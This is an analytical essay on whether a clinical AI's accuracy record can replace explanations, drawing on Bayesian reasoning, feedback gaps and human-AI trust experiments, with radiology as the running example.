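This is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it looks convincing, but reliability can justify belief in P too. Researchers can change the features named in P and see whether A's output changes as P implies, and after many such tests P has its own track record. Clinicians also often use explanations in ways that don't require P to be faithful. If a heat map draws a radiologist's eye to a patch in the lung, she can look at the patch and decide whether it is a tumour.

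Durán and Jongsma do not go as far as step 5. They hold that a justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for a justified action, and leave aside the possibility that a reliable algorithm could make experts' decisions worse.

An AI can also become less reliable over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. When scans are ambiguous, it rightly leans towards a serious diagnosis for patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may still lean that way, and some patients may then have unnecessary surgery. A patient who recovers after an unneeded operation looks like a success, so doctors would have trouble noticing the errors and the algorithm's record would seem as good as ever. If the algorithm listed the patient's address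 among the factors that influenced its judgment, a doctor who knew about the factory might notice the problem, but regular retesting by the hospital would be a surer safeguard.

Véliz and colleagues also worry about complacency. They suggest that clinicians might be somewhat less prone to it if they can retrace an algorithm's recommendations, but they call it an open question whether algorithms that nobody can follow cause more complacency than others.

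### Averages and single patients

The software's average accuracy doesn't show whether it is right about a particular patient, so a clinician who knows its track record may still need help finding its errors. An explanation can help only if it tends to look different when the software is wrong.

Suppose the software flags 1,000 films and 950 of the flags are right. Suppose also that the heat map highlights something irrelevant, such as a pacemaker lead, on 20 of the 50 wrong flags (40%) and 19 of the 950 right ones (2%). A radiologist who rechecks those 39 films has a chance to correct 20 errors, and the chance of an error among the other 961 flags falls from 5% to about 3%. She would lose a lot by ignoring the heat maps. But if irrelevant highlights appeared on 10% of right and wrong flags alike, the chance of error would be 5% whatever the heat map showed, and she would lose nothing by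 ignoring it. Experiments are needed to find out which case real explanations resemble more.

A defender of the argument can point out that checking heat maps helps less as the software improves. If 995 of the 1,000 flags are right and the heat maps behave as in the first case, strange ones appear on 2 wrong flags and about 20 right ones. The radiologist still has to look at 1,000 heat maps, but she finds 2 errors instead of 20. At some level of accuracy her time would be better spent on something else, although that level depends on how much harm each missed error does.

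The defender can also reply that explanations rely on averages too, since a strange heat map is a warning only to someone who has learned from past cases that strange heat maps often accompany errors. This is true, but it weakens the claim that a track record replaces explanations. The radiologist who dismisses a mark on a nipple shadow uses both, because the mark's position shows her what the software responded to and she knows from experience that it often makes this mistake. A newcomer could do less with the same mark. If long-term users do learn where their software fails, they may get more out of an explanation than they did at first, even as they ask for fewer.

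### Purposes other than trust

Step 3 is vulnerable because clinicians also use explanations to learn, to choose treatments and to justify their decisions. A track record does not serve those purposes well, so clinicians will probably still want explanations for them. A defender could accept this and claim only that clinicians want fewer explanations for deciding whether to trust the AI. That narrower claim is easier to believe, but it would not justify removing explanations.

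Blackman and Veerapen offer a bolder defence, arguing that doctors can do some of these jobs without an explanation from the AI. Patients already consent to treatment for idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause, and for conditions that doctors diagnose by ruling out the alternatives. Consent requires that patients understand the likely benefits and harms, which a doctor can describe without knowing how the software reached its result.

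Blackman and Veerapen also pose a dilemma about AI that recommends treatments. If the clinician has other knowledge to draw on, she can assess the recommendation and justify her plan without an explanation from the AI. If she has none, she could not judge the explanation anyway. But people can often check reasoning that they could not have produced. A doctor who would not have thought of a rare drug interaction may confirm it in a minute once the software names it. Blackman and Veerapen also concede that an explanation might make the clinician's assessment easier. Their dilemma therefore supports allowing unexplained AI better than it supports the claim that clinicians lose nothing without explanations.

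Some recommendations also depend on values. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a doctor whose algorithm recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on an assumption about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither of them can find out what that assumption is. Diagnosis can involve similar judgements, such as what counts as a normal body. Clinicians would not discover these judgements from a record of correct outputs, because whoever decided which outputs were correct may have made the same ones.

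## How much a clinician can learn about accuracy from experience

The argument that a good track record replaces explanations depends on clinicians learning, with use, how often a system is right and on which kinds of case. A radiologist who found out the correct answer for every film, forgot nothing and drew exactly the conclusions her cases supported would still need most of a working year to learn some important facts about her software. Real radiologists learn more slowly, because they never hear about many of its mistakes.

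### Updating a belief about accuracy

The radiologist has some belief about the software's accuracy before she uses it. Statisticians often represent such a belief with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely she thinks each possible accuracy between 0% and 100% is. Two numbers, a and b, set the curve's shape. They act like imaginary past cases, as though she had already seen the software be right a times and wrong b times. If she then sees s correct outputs and f wrong ones, she adds them on:

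new belief = Beta(a + s, b + f)

She then estimates the chance that the next output will be right as (a + s) / (a + b + s + f).

A common starting point is Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy as equally likely. From there, *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021) models trust in a partner after s successes and f failures as Beta(s + 1, f + 1). Suppose the radiologist starts with Beta(1, 1) and sees 19 correct outputs and one wrong one. Her estimate is 20/22, or 91%, with a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 76% and 99%. After 190 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, her estimate is about 95% and the range narrows to 91% to 97%. At 31 films a day, roughly the average among the chest radiologists Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed, she would see those 200 outputs in about a week.

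A clinician's starting belief matters most while the record is short. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in its first 167 patients. Someone who began by treating every possible level of risk as equally likely could conclude that the risk was below about 1.8%. Someone who expected the new agent to resemble the old one, which harmed 15 patients in 10,000, could conclude that it was below about 0.11%. Likewise, a radiologist who starts from the developer's published figures may know more on her first day than a month of use could teach her, if the figures apply to her patients.

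People adjust their beliefs less than the formula implies. In the experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants moved their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction but only about half as far.

### What a 95% record hides

Clinicians can learn overall accuracy quickly, but it can be high even when most flags are wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 chest films. With the same 1% prevalence and 90% sensitivity but a specificity of 95%, the software would classify about 950 films (95%) correctly. Only 9 of its roughly 59 flags (about 15%) would be correct, and it would miss one of the ten patients with the disease. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the films correctly but miss all ten patients.

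Flags that are right 15% of the time can still be useful, since they raise the chance of disease from 1% to 15%. But a radiologist reading 31 films a day would see nearly two flags a day, most of them false alarms, while the software would miss disease in only about one of her films every 32 working days. Her impression of the software would come mainly from its false alarms, although a miss may do much more harm.

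Real software may be less accurate than the example assumes. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* cites a review of 503 studies in which AI had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% for chest X-ray abnormalities. At a prevalence of 1%, about 7% of such a system's flags would be right.

After four years, the radiologist has seen more than 20,000 outputs, but far fewer help her judge how often the software misses disease. The table shows what an ideal learner starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior could know after 20,000 films.

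| What she wants to know | True value | Relevant cases | Range she could narrow it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often any output is right | 95% | 20,000 | 94.7% to 95.3% |
| How often a flag is right | 15% | 1,170 | 13% to 18% |
| How often it flags a diseased film | 90% | 200 | 85% to 93% |

So even with perfect feedback, she could not be sure after four years whether the software misses one diseased film in 7 or one in 14.

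### How many cases it takes to rule out misses

A radiologist who has checked n independent cases and found no errors by her software can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, though she may conclude that it never misses a disease. This bound is called the rule of three. If errors occur at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n.

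She therefore needs 60 confirmed cases of the disease without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 5%. The exact formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives 4.9% for 60 cases, so the shortcut is accurate enough. If 1% of patients have the disease, she will need to read about 6,000 films to see 60 cases, which takes about 194 working days at 31 films a day. If one patient in 1,000 has it, she will need 60,000 films and more than eight years.

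A short run without a miss is weak evidence that the software is accurate. Software that misses 10% of diseased films has a 35% chance of catching the first ten. If 1% of films show disease, about a third of the radiologists who used it would see no miss in their first 1,000 films. The chance that it catches the first 60 diseased films is about 0.2%.

A record without false alarms can also mislead a clinician about the next alarm. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never raised false alarms, she would certainly have had the disorder. But Winkler and colleagues estimated from the record and expert opinion that the test raised a false alarm in about one healthy baby in 14,000. The disorder affected only about one baby in 250,000, so false alarms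 would greatly outnumber real cases, and Casey's chance of having it was about 5%. A radiologist whose software reports a very rare disease for the first time is in a similar position, and the software's thousands of correct negatives should give her less confidence in that report than she might expect.

### What clinicians find out in practice

All of this assumes she learns the correct answer for every film. In practice, how easily she can recognise an error depends on its type. She can recognise many false alarms from the film itself, such as those caused by the nipple shadows and electrocardiogram leads that the Thai radiologists described. One of them said their training let them guess where false positives were likely to occur. *Navigating the Spectrum* reports that chest X-ray AI alone marked 1.7 times as many positive findings as radiologists working with its help, which suggests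 that radiologists reject many flags, though they may sometimes be wrong to do so.

Misses are harder to see because nothing on the screen draws attention to them. Suppose the software misses 100 of 1,000 diseased films, and a radiologist reading alone would miss 200. If their errors are unrelated, she will catch 80 of the software's 100 misses. She will then know of 980 diseased films and count 80 misses, or 8%, close to the true 10%. But some films are hard for both, such as one with a faint tumour behind a rib. If she catches only 30 of the software's misses, she will know of 930 diseased films and put its miss rate at 3%. She will remember the 70 films they both missed as cases the software got right.

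Agreement with the software can therefore seem like proof that it is right. Several radiologists interviewed by Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong read the film, formed a preliminary diagnosis, consulted the AI and then went back to compare. One said that if the AI flagged the area she was already concerned about, "then we're done." Her agreement is good evidence if she has read the film independently. If she is right 90% of the time, the software is right 95% of the time and their errors on a yes-or-no question are unrelated, more than 99% of the answers they agree on will be right. If she adopts the software's answer, the answers they agree on will be right only 95% of the time, the same as the software alone, so her agreement adds no evidence.

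Most readers are probably somewhere in between, and their agreement rate does not show where. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of chest X-ray AI at two British hospital organisations. The researchers did not have the correct diagnoses, so they could not tell whether readers who accepted more of the AI's outputs over three months had come to trust it appropriately or had become less critical.

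To learn about the errors she shares with the software, a clinician needs outcome feedback, meaning she later finds out what the patient had. Breast radiologists are relatively well placed to get it. Those interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* could compare their readings with biopsy results and, if they had access to the clinic's records, review missed cancers. But biopsy results come mainly from women already suspected of having cancer. A woman cleared by both the radiologist and the software has no biopsy, and if her cancer is found two years later, she may be at another clinic.

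Emergency clinicians often have to find out for themselves what happened to their patients. Participants in the research for *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* said this information was usually unavailable after patients left. Some kept handwritten lists of patients to look up later or exchanged contact details with them. The outcomes they did hear about were mostly bad. A clinician in *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* said they often got no feedback unless a patient came back or had to be admitted after treatment failed. A doctor could therefore come to distrust good software after hearing mainly about failures, or believe that poor software never fails because they hear nothing.

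The clearest figures come from ambulance services. Kästner, Lücker and colleagues (2025), in *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, surveyed 428 ambulance and emergency staff in Germany. Among emergency physicians, 57.5% said they at least occasionally learned about a patient's further treatment after the journey to hospital, compared with between 14% and 29% in each of the other professions. Of those who heard, 93% found out by asking hospital staff. Almost four in five of the staff who wanted to know the hospital's diagnosis wanted it as soon as possible, and nobody chose a limit of three months or more. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from one state, so the figures may not represent Germany as a whole.

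Clinicians who give remote second opinions may hear even less about what happened to their patients. *Teledermatology in Low-Resource Settings* describes a service in which specialists advised the humanitarian organisation Médecins Sans Frontières on skin diseases. Very few of the 13 specialists who answered a survey had received any follow-up on their patients, although five of the nine referring clinicians had obtained some.

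None of these studies examined AI, but a doctor who does not learn what a patient had cannot learn whether the software was right about that patient. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes the same problem with doctors' own diagnoses. It warns that doctors may never discover some of their errors and often never learn how their patients fared, and it links missing feedback to overconfidence. In the AI-advice experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants learned to rely more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they received the correct answers.

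Even good feedback may arrive too late to be useful. Ewals and colleagues used a five-year follow-up period for lung nodules. If a radiologist waited that long for each answer, her hospital might already have replaced the software she was learning about.

A hospital could shorten the wait by pooling cases. Ten radiologists each reading 31 films a day would read 6,000 films in about 19 working days, and the hospital could check those films against later scans and biopsies. Each radiologist would then have a far better record than her own memory, but it would be system-level information from an audit rather than something she learned from use.

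### Why an average misleads about particular findings

A clinician also needs to know which kinds of cases the software gets wrong, because its accuracy on some kinds can be far below its average. For example, if software is right about half the patients in a group that makes up 5% of all patients, and about 97.4% of everyone else, it is right about 95% of the time overall.

The AI in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* marked 420 suspicious areas on mammograms, and 304 of them were false alarms. Among masses, 92 of 121 marks were right (76%). Among microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), only 16 of 121 were right (13%), and all 33 marks on larger calcium deposits were false alarms. A reader who remembered only that about 28% of all marks were right would therefore trust the AI's marks on masses too little and its marks on calcium too much.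 The share of correct marks would probably be lower in ordinary screening, because the researchers deliberately included many women with cancer.

The second readers in that study corrected 63% of the false alarms on larger calcium deposits but only 21% of those on masses. They may have learned that the software was more reliable on masses, or they may have found harmless calcium easier to recognise. Either way, readers are most likely to miss the software's errors on the type of finding where it is usually right.

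A clinician can keep a separate record for each finding, but each record then contains fewer cases. The rule of three applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes in discussing drug side effects. If one in 20 of the diseased patients is under 30, a radiologist needs to read about 120,000 films to see 60 such patients, which would take her about 17 years. She could quickly learn from her own cases that the software confuses nipple shadows with disease, because she sees that error often, but not how well it detects a rare tumour in young patients.

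An ideal learner would start from the software's average accuracy and adjust that estimate for each kind of finding as she saw more cases. For common findings, she would soon rely mostly on her own experience, but for rare ones she would still rely mainly on the average or on the developer's tests. So the claim that clinicians learn where a system fails is plausible for frequent, visible errors and weak for rare or hidden ones.

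### How a track record expires

The clinician has learned only how the version of the software she used performed on the patients she had. If the software or her patients change, some of her past cases are no longer evidence about the next one, but the formula for updating her belief would still give them full weight.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Errors fall from 50 to 20 per 1,000 predictions, but those 20 may be in the predictions for elderly patients, which she no longer checks.

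To test the idea, online workers played a game in which they judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a player could accept the advice, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the answer for certain and earn nothing. Accepting all the advice would earn nothing on average, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through, some players received a version that was right 85% of the time.

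When the new version made no new kinds of error, players did better. When it was equally accurate but failed on different objects, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn its mistakes. The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so players could not judge an object by looking at it, as a radiologist can with a film. Clinicians might therefore cope better with an update. But the players learned the result of every decision immediately. A clinician who rarely hears outcomes would take much longer to learn the updated system's weaknesses.

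Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict deaths in hospital, reoffending and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger sample made every model better at ranking cases by risk, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest was for a model predicting deaths in hospital, which got 60% of its predecessor's correct cases wrong. Commercial updates probably change a model less than a 25-fold increase in training data does, so their scores may be higher. Developers can also train the new model with an extra penalty for new errors, which the researchers found could raise compatibility considerably with little loss of accuracy.

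A new version can score high and still cause the doctor serious problems, depending on which cases it gets wrong. In the readmission example, if all 20 errors are new, the new version keeps 930 of the old one's 950 correct answers, a score of 98%. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring the penalty to each user, and the gains varied widely between users. Tailoring would be awkward in a hospital, where colleagues might get different answers for the same film.

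Users may notice an update because the software behaves differently. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), which describes an experiment on unannounced updates, notes that users of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika had discussed or protested about changes in behaviour. Some changes to diagnostic software would be just as obvious. If the specificity in the earlier example fell from 95% to 90%, a radiologist would see more than three flags a day instead of two and would probably notice within weeks. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would be harder to notice, because the software would miss only one more diseased film every 32 working days. Even if she found out about every miss, she would need about 70 diseased films, or 226 working days, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a standard statistical test.

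Users may also keep trusting a system after it gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often maintained their trust after an update reduced performance. It also cites other work in which simply telling users about an update helped repair trust after failures.

A system's performance can change without any update. Luis and colleagues list several possible causes, including new scanners, different imaging procedures and changes in how common a disease is. If the disease in the earlier example became twice as common, the share of correct flags would rise from 15% to 27% with the same software. The researchers also ran two commercial chest X-ray systems on 898 past films and looked for shifts in how often each system reported a finding. Neither system was updated in that time. One began to report a type of lung opacity more often than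 expected and two findings in the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. A radiologist could hardly have noticed these shifts from memory, and they may be due to chance or a different mix of patients, because the researchers tested many findings and adjusted only for age and sex.

In the United States, manufacturers can get advance permission for a plan to change an AI device. Guidance that the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024 recommends, but does not require, that such a device's labelling warn users that updates may change its performance. It also recommends that manufacturers summarise each change they make under the plan, including any effect on performance. A new average accuracy figure would be of limited use to a radiologist with four years' experience. She needs to know which findings the new version gets wrong that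 the old one got right, because she has learned not to check those.

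## How trust changes over repeated use in experiments

If clinicians come to trust a system because of its track record, explanations should affect their trust less as that record grows. Experiments can test this more directly than interviews, because researchers control how often the system is right and who sees explanations. But most participants in the relevant experiments were not clinicians, and many experiments lasted an hour or less.

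### Seeing results and seeing reasons

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of explanations and of learning the results in two online experiments with 1,511 members of the public. Participants read about couples from a speed-dating event and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw a prediction from an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could change their estimate. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the AI, either in general or for that couple. Some people in each group also learned after each answer what the couple had done. The task took less than 20 minutes, and the researchers analysed ten couples per person.

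The researchers measured weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's estimate. They call it behavioural trust, although it measures reliance. Learning the outcomes raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by 0.09 to 0.15, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

If outcomes can replace explanations, the explanatory charts should have helped less when participants also learned the outcomes. Ahn and colleagues did not find this. But the charts had so little effect to begin with that the experiments might not have detected the change even if that effect had disappeared entirely.

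Learning the outcomes also made people's use of the advice more extreme. The share of answers that went past the AI's prediction rose from 8% to 21%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3% to 7%. When participants followed the AI and then learned that their own first guess had been closer, they trusted it much less on later couples and often moved away from its advice. Their trust followed the results, but they saw only ten. An ideal learner who started with no opinion and saw the AI get eight of ten couples right could only narrow its accuracy to between about 48% and 94%. Outcome feedback significantly improved people's predictions in only one of the two experiments.

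### Accuracy and explanations over a run of cases

*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) reports an experiment in which people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with an AI's advice. The experiment varied whether the AI was highly accurate and whether its explanations resembled human reasoning. People trusted the accurate AI more, and their trust in it rose over the 20 cases. Human-like explanations raised trust only when the AI was accurate.

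*Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports the same design and a replication with similar results. In this analysis, human-like explanations increased reliance only on the accurate AI. People who trusted the AI on earlier cases tended to trust it on later ones, and Kahr and colleagues found that trust and reliance each influenced the other on later cases.

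These results support the claim that trust follows accuracy. They fit less well with the claim that a good record makes explanations redundant, because explanations had an effect only for the AI with the good record. People may have found a human-like explanation convincing only when the advice was already sensible. However, the experiment only compared two styles of explanation, so it could not show what would have happened without any.

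Explanations can also affect how people interpret a system's track record. *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 study by Holliday and colleagues of trust within a single session, in which explanations gave users the impression that the system was learning and so increased their trust. A radiologist with the same impression might dismiss last month's errors, believing the software had since learned to avoid them. She would usually be wrong, because most diagnostic software changes only when its developer updates it.

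The most useful kind of explanation may also change over time. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), an experiment on financial advice, people were more likely to adopt an AI's advice at first if the explanation gave the model's accuracy. Later, the explanation that best promoted trust depended on the situation. After a single failure, far fewer people took the advice.

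### Why one failure can outweigh several successes

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this kind of drop. Their formula resembles the one for the ideal learner, who counts every output equally, but it weights successes and failures differently. Predicted trust is α / (α + β), where α and β represent a person's experience so far. Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β.

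In one of their illustrations, a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. Suppose a radiologist starts with α = 60 and β = 40, giving her a trust of 0.60, and then sees three correct outputs and one error. The table compares her with a learner who starts at the same point but adds 20 for either result.

| Output | Trust if failures count more | Trust if both count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
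| Correct | 80/120 = 0.67 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
| Correct | 100/140 = 0.71 | 100/140 = 0.71 |
| Correct | 120/160 = 0.75 | 120/160 = 0.75 |
| Wrong | 120/210 = 0.57 | 120/180 = 0.67 |

One error leaves the radiologist with less trust than she had before she used the software. She needs eight more correct outputs to return to 0.75, while the other learner needs three. Each error lowers trust less as experience accumulates. If she had seen 95 correct outputs and five wrong ones, another error would lower her trust only from 0.87 to 0.85.

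Trust can reasonably fall more after a failure than it rises after a success. Someone who already expects the software to be right 95% of the time learns little from another correct output. If her belief is Beta(19, 1), a success raises her estimate from 95% to 95.2%, but a failure lowers it to 90.5%, even though she gives both equal weight. Part of a sharp fall in trust after one error is therefore what an ideal learner would show. Guo and Yang's model adds a further penalty for failures.

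That penalty persists with long use. If the software is right at a constant rate r, trust in the model settles at r·w_s / (r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f). With the weights above and software that is right 95% of the time, trust settles at 0.88, and further use doesn't raise it. Trust is an attitude, not an estimate of accuracy, so 0.88 isn't necessarily too low. But two radiologists who see the software perform equally well could settle at different levels of trust because they react differently to errors.

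Now suppose she notices only two of every five errors and counts the others as successes. Her trust then settles at about 0.95, because the errors she misses happen to offset the extra weight she gives the ones she sees. If she notices only one in five, it settles at about 0.98. Clinicians rarely learn of all of a system's errors, so their trust could end up too high even if they react strongly to each one they know about.

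Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones' warnings were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials over about an hour. Failures affected most people's trust more than successes did. The model's predictions of trust were off by about 0.07 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, a smaller error than two earlier models had.

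Some participants did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their trust fluctuated widely. Four other people reported very low trust almost throughout, regardless of how the drones performed. A clinician like those four might never come to trust good software by using it. The model also assumes that people learn immediately whether each output was right and that the system's accuracy stays constant. Neither assumption is safe in a hospital.

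### Whether early errors leave a lasting mark

In this model, as for the ideal learner, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. Several researchers have concluded that order does matter, and that people judge a system largely by their first experiences of it. If so, two clinicians who had seen the same software succeed and fail equally often could trust it differently because one of them saw its errors in the first week.

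Tolmeijer and colleagues tested this with 201 people recruited online, who took part in three sessions over a week. In each session, participants twice searched 12 houses for the one that met a list of requirements, and could ask a system for a suggestion. The system was either always right or always wrong within a session, and eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions. Participants filled out a trust questionnaire at the end of each session.

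The group with three accurate sessions trusted the system more than any group with two. Trust fell when an inaccurate session followed an accurate one. Among groups with only one accurate session, those who had it first reported higher average trust than those who had it last. Tolmeijer and colleagues take this as evidence that first impressions matter.

A difference in average trust doesn't establish that first impressions last, because the average covers all three sessions. Suppose an ideal learner starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts each session as one success or failure. If only the first session is good, the learner's estimates are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40, an average of 0.52. If only the last session is good, they are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, an average of 0.33. Both learners end at 0.40, so neither has a lasting first impression. Among the groups with two accurate sessions, order made no significant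 difference to average trust. People who had an inaccurate session followed by two accurate ones trusted the system more after each session.

The groups were also small, with 24 to 26 people in each. By the start of the third session, two groups had each been through two inaccurate sessions, yet 63% of one and 33% of the other asked for the system's suggestion. Groups of this size can therefore differ a lot for reasons unrelated to the system's record.

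Among people who asked for a suggestion in an inaccurate third session after two accurate ones, only 11% submitted the wrong house, about the same as the 13% to 14% among people for whom the system had always been wrong. A good record did not make people more likely to accept bad advice in this task, where they could click on a house and check it against the requirements. The closest medical equivalent is a mark on an X-ray that a radiologist can look at and judge for herself, rather than a risk score.

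Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared people with and without the knowledge to recognise errors. Some of the 116 participants had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, and the others knew little about the subject. Each person spent about 20 minutes reviewing 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a label and a highlighted region that explained it. Only 19 of the 40 labels were right. Half the conditions showed the correct labels first, and the other half showed the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust after every five pictures.

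The order made little difference among the novices, which Nourani and colleagues attribute to the novices' inability to spot the errors. Experienced participants who saw the errors first had lower average trust than every other group. Those who saw the correct labels first changed their trust the most as the errors appeared. The researchers conclude that early errors give experts a negative first impression, while early successes leave them able to adjust their trust.

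A heavier weight on failures could produce the same pattern. With the weights and starting point in the table above, trust after five pictures would be 0.80 in the correct-first order and 0.17 in the wrong-first order, and both would end at 0.29. The correct-first group would have changed more and had higher average trust.

The clearest test is to place the same error early or late in an otherwise good record. In *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases before and after seeing an AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors and recovered quickly in both cases. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. These results fit the model's prediction that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional error, and they suggest that the damage from a bad start can be temporary.

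A bad start could still matter a great deal in a hospital if clinicians stop using the software before their trust in it can recover. Participants in the experiments kept receiving advice, but a radiologist who ignores the software after a bad first week sees few of its later successes.

### Reported trust and actual use

The trust people report and what they do can change differently, though the argument about track records treats trust as a single thing that rises with good results. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which 131 people classified 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. The participants, 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online, had classified the same images without advice at least a day earlier. Some sorted geometric shapes by an undisclosed rule, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated.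 The advice was about 90% accurate for the first 72 images, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the last 72.

Participants performed worse while the advice was bad. When it improved, their performance returned to its earlier level, and they reported using the advice as much as before. Half of them were told to remain sceptical and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These instructions did not improve their performance and slightly reduced the benefit they got from correct advice.

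It is unclear how reported trust changed after the advice got worse. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that trust rose and distrust fell, but they report the opposite in their results and conclusion. Their statistical estimate for the change in trust is positive, which would normally mean a rise, but they interpret it as a fall. If trust did rise, it would be strong evidence that people's feelings about a system can move in the opposite direction to its recent performance. In either case, when the advice improved, use of the advice returned to its starting level but reported trust did not. A hospital that surveyed such users about their trust would therefore get a misleading picture of how much they used the advice.

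*The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from Eindhoven, also concludes that trust and reliance develop differently over time. It includes one of the longer experiments, in which participants planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks. Across the thesis's studies, some early experiences led people to temporarily rely on the AI too much or too little after its performance changed. People also became more tolerant of a system's errors as they grew familiar with it, which the thesis notes may not always be appropriate. Tolerance is reasonable when a good system makes few errors, but it would be harmful after an update that made such errors common.

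### Explanations when something unexpected happens

Explanations might matter at particular moments, no matter how long someone has used the system. In the first experiment of Alam and Mueller's (2021) *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust in AI*, 80 undergraduates played patients with stomach pain and other symptoms who consulted an AI called MediBot over six simulated weeks. The exercise took about 20 minutes, with crosswords between the weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition given the symptoms. When the patient did not get better, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease.

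One group received no explanations. A second saw an introduction to how MediBot works, which warned that its first diagnosis might be wrong. A third received a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with the reasons for MediBot's decision. The weekly explanations improved satisfaction mainly around the change of diagnosis, with little effect before it or after the new diagnosis had resolved the case. The introduction did not reduce the fall in satisfaction, but at the end, people who saw it understood MediBot's method better than those who received no explanations.

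This fits the HIV clinician's expectation of opening explanations only in a disagreement, and suggests that demand for explanations would rise and fall with surprising events instead of declining steadily. The experiment supports this better for satisfaction than for trust, because the effect of explanations on trust ratings did not differ significantly from week to week. The students were also playing patients, who have less medical knowledge than clinicians and cannot check a diagnosis in the same way.

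Surprise also appears to explain much of the effect of errors on trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people online rated six job applicants from their CVs, with an AI's suitability rating for each. Three of the AI's ratings were accurate and three were 40% too low. People trusted the AI less after inaccurate ratings, and violated expectations statistically accounted for the whole drop. The researchers settled on this explanation after registering their plans, so it needs testing in a new study.

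Half the participants also saw explanations of the ratings. The explanations made people stay closer to the inaccurate ratings, although the researchers had expected them to help people spot the errors. They made little difference when the ratings were accurate. A good track record could have a similar effect if it led a clinician to assume that a surprising output was right and her own expectation was wrong. The surprise would then not prompt her to check, and an explanation might reassure her further.

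### What carries over to clinicians

*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to ordinary work by giving 51 food-delivery and ride-hailing gig drivers an AI planning tool that recommended when to work and estimated how much they would earn. The drivers had their own income at stake and could compare the estimates with their actual earnings. Their trust in the tool and willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were.

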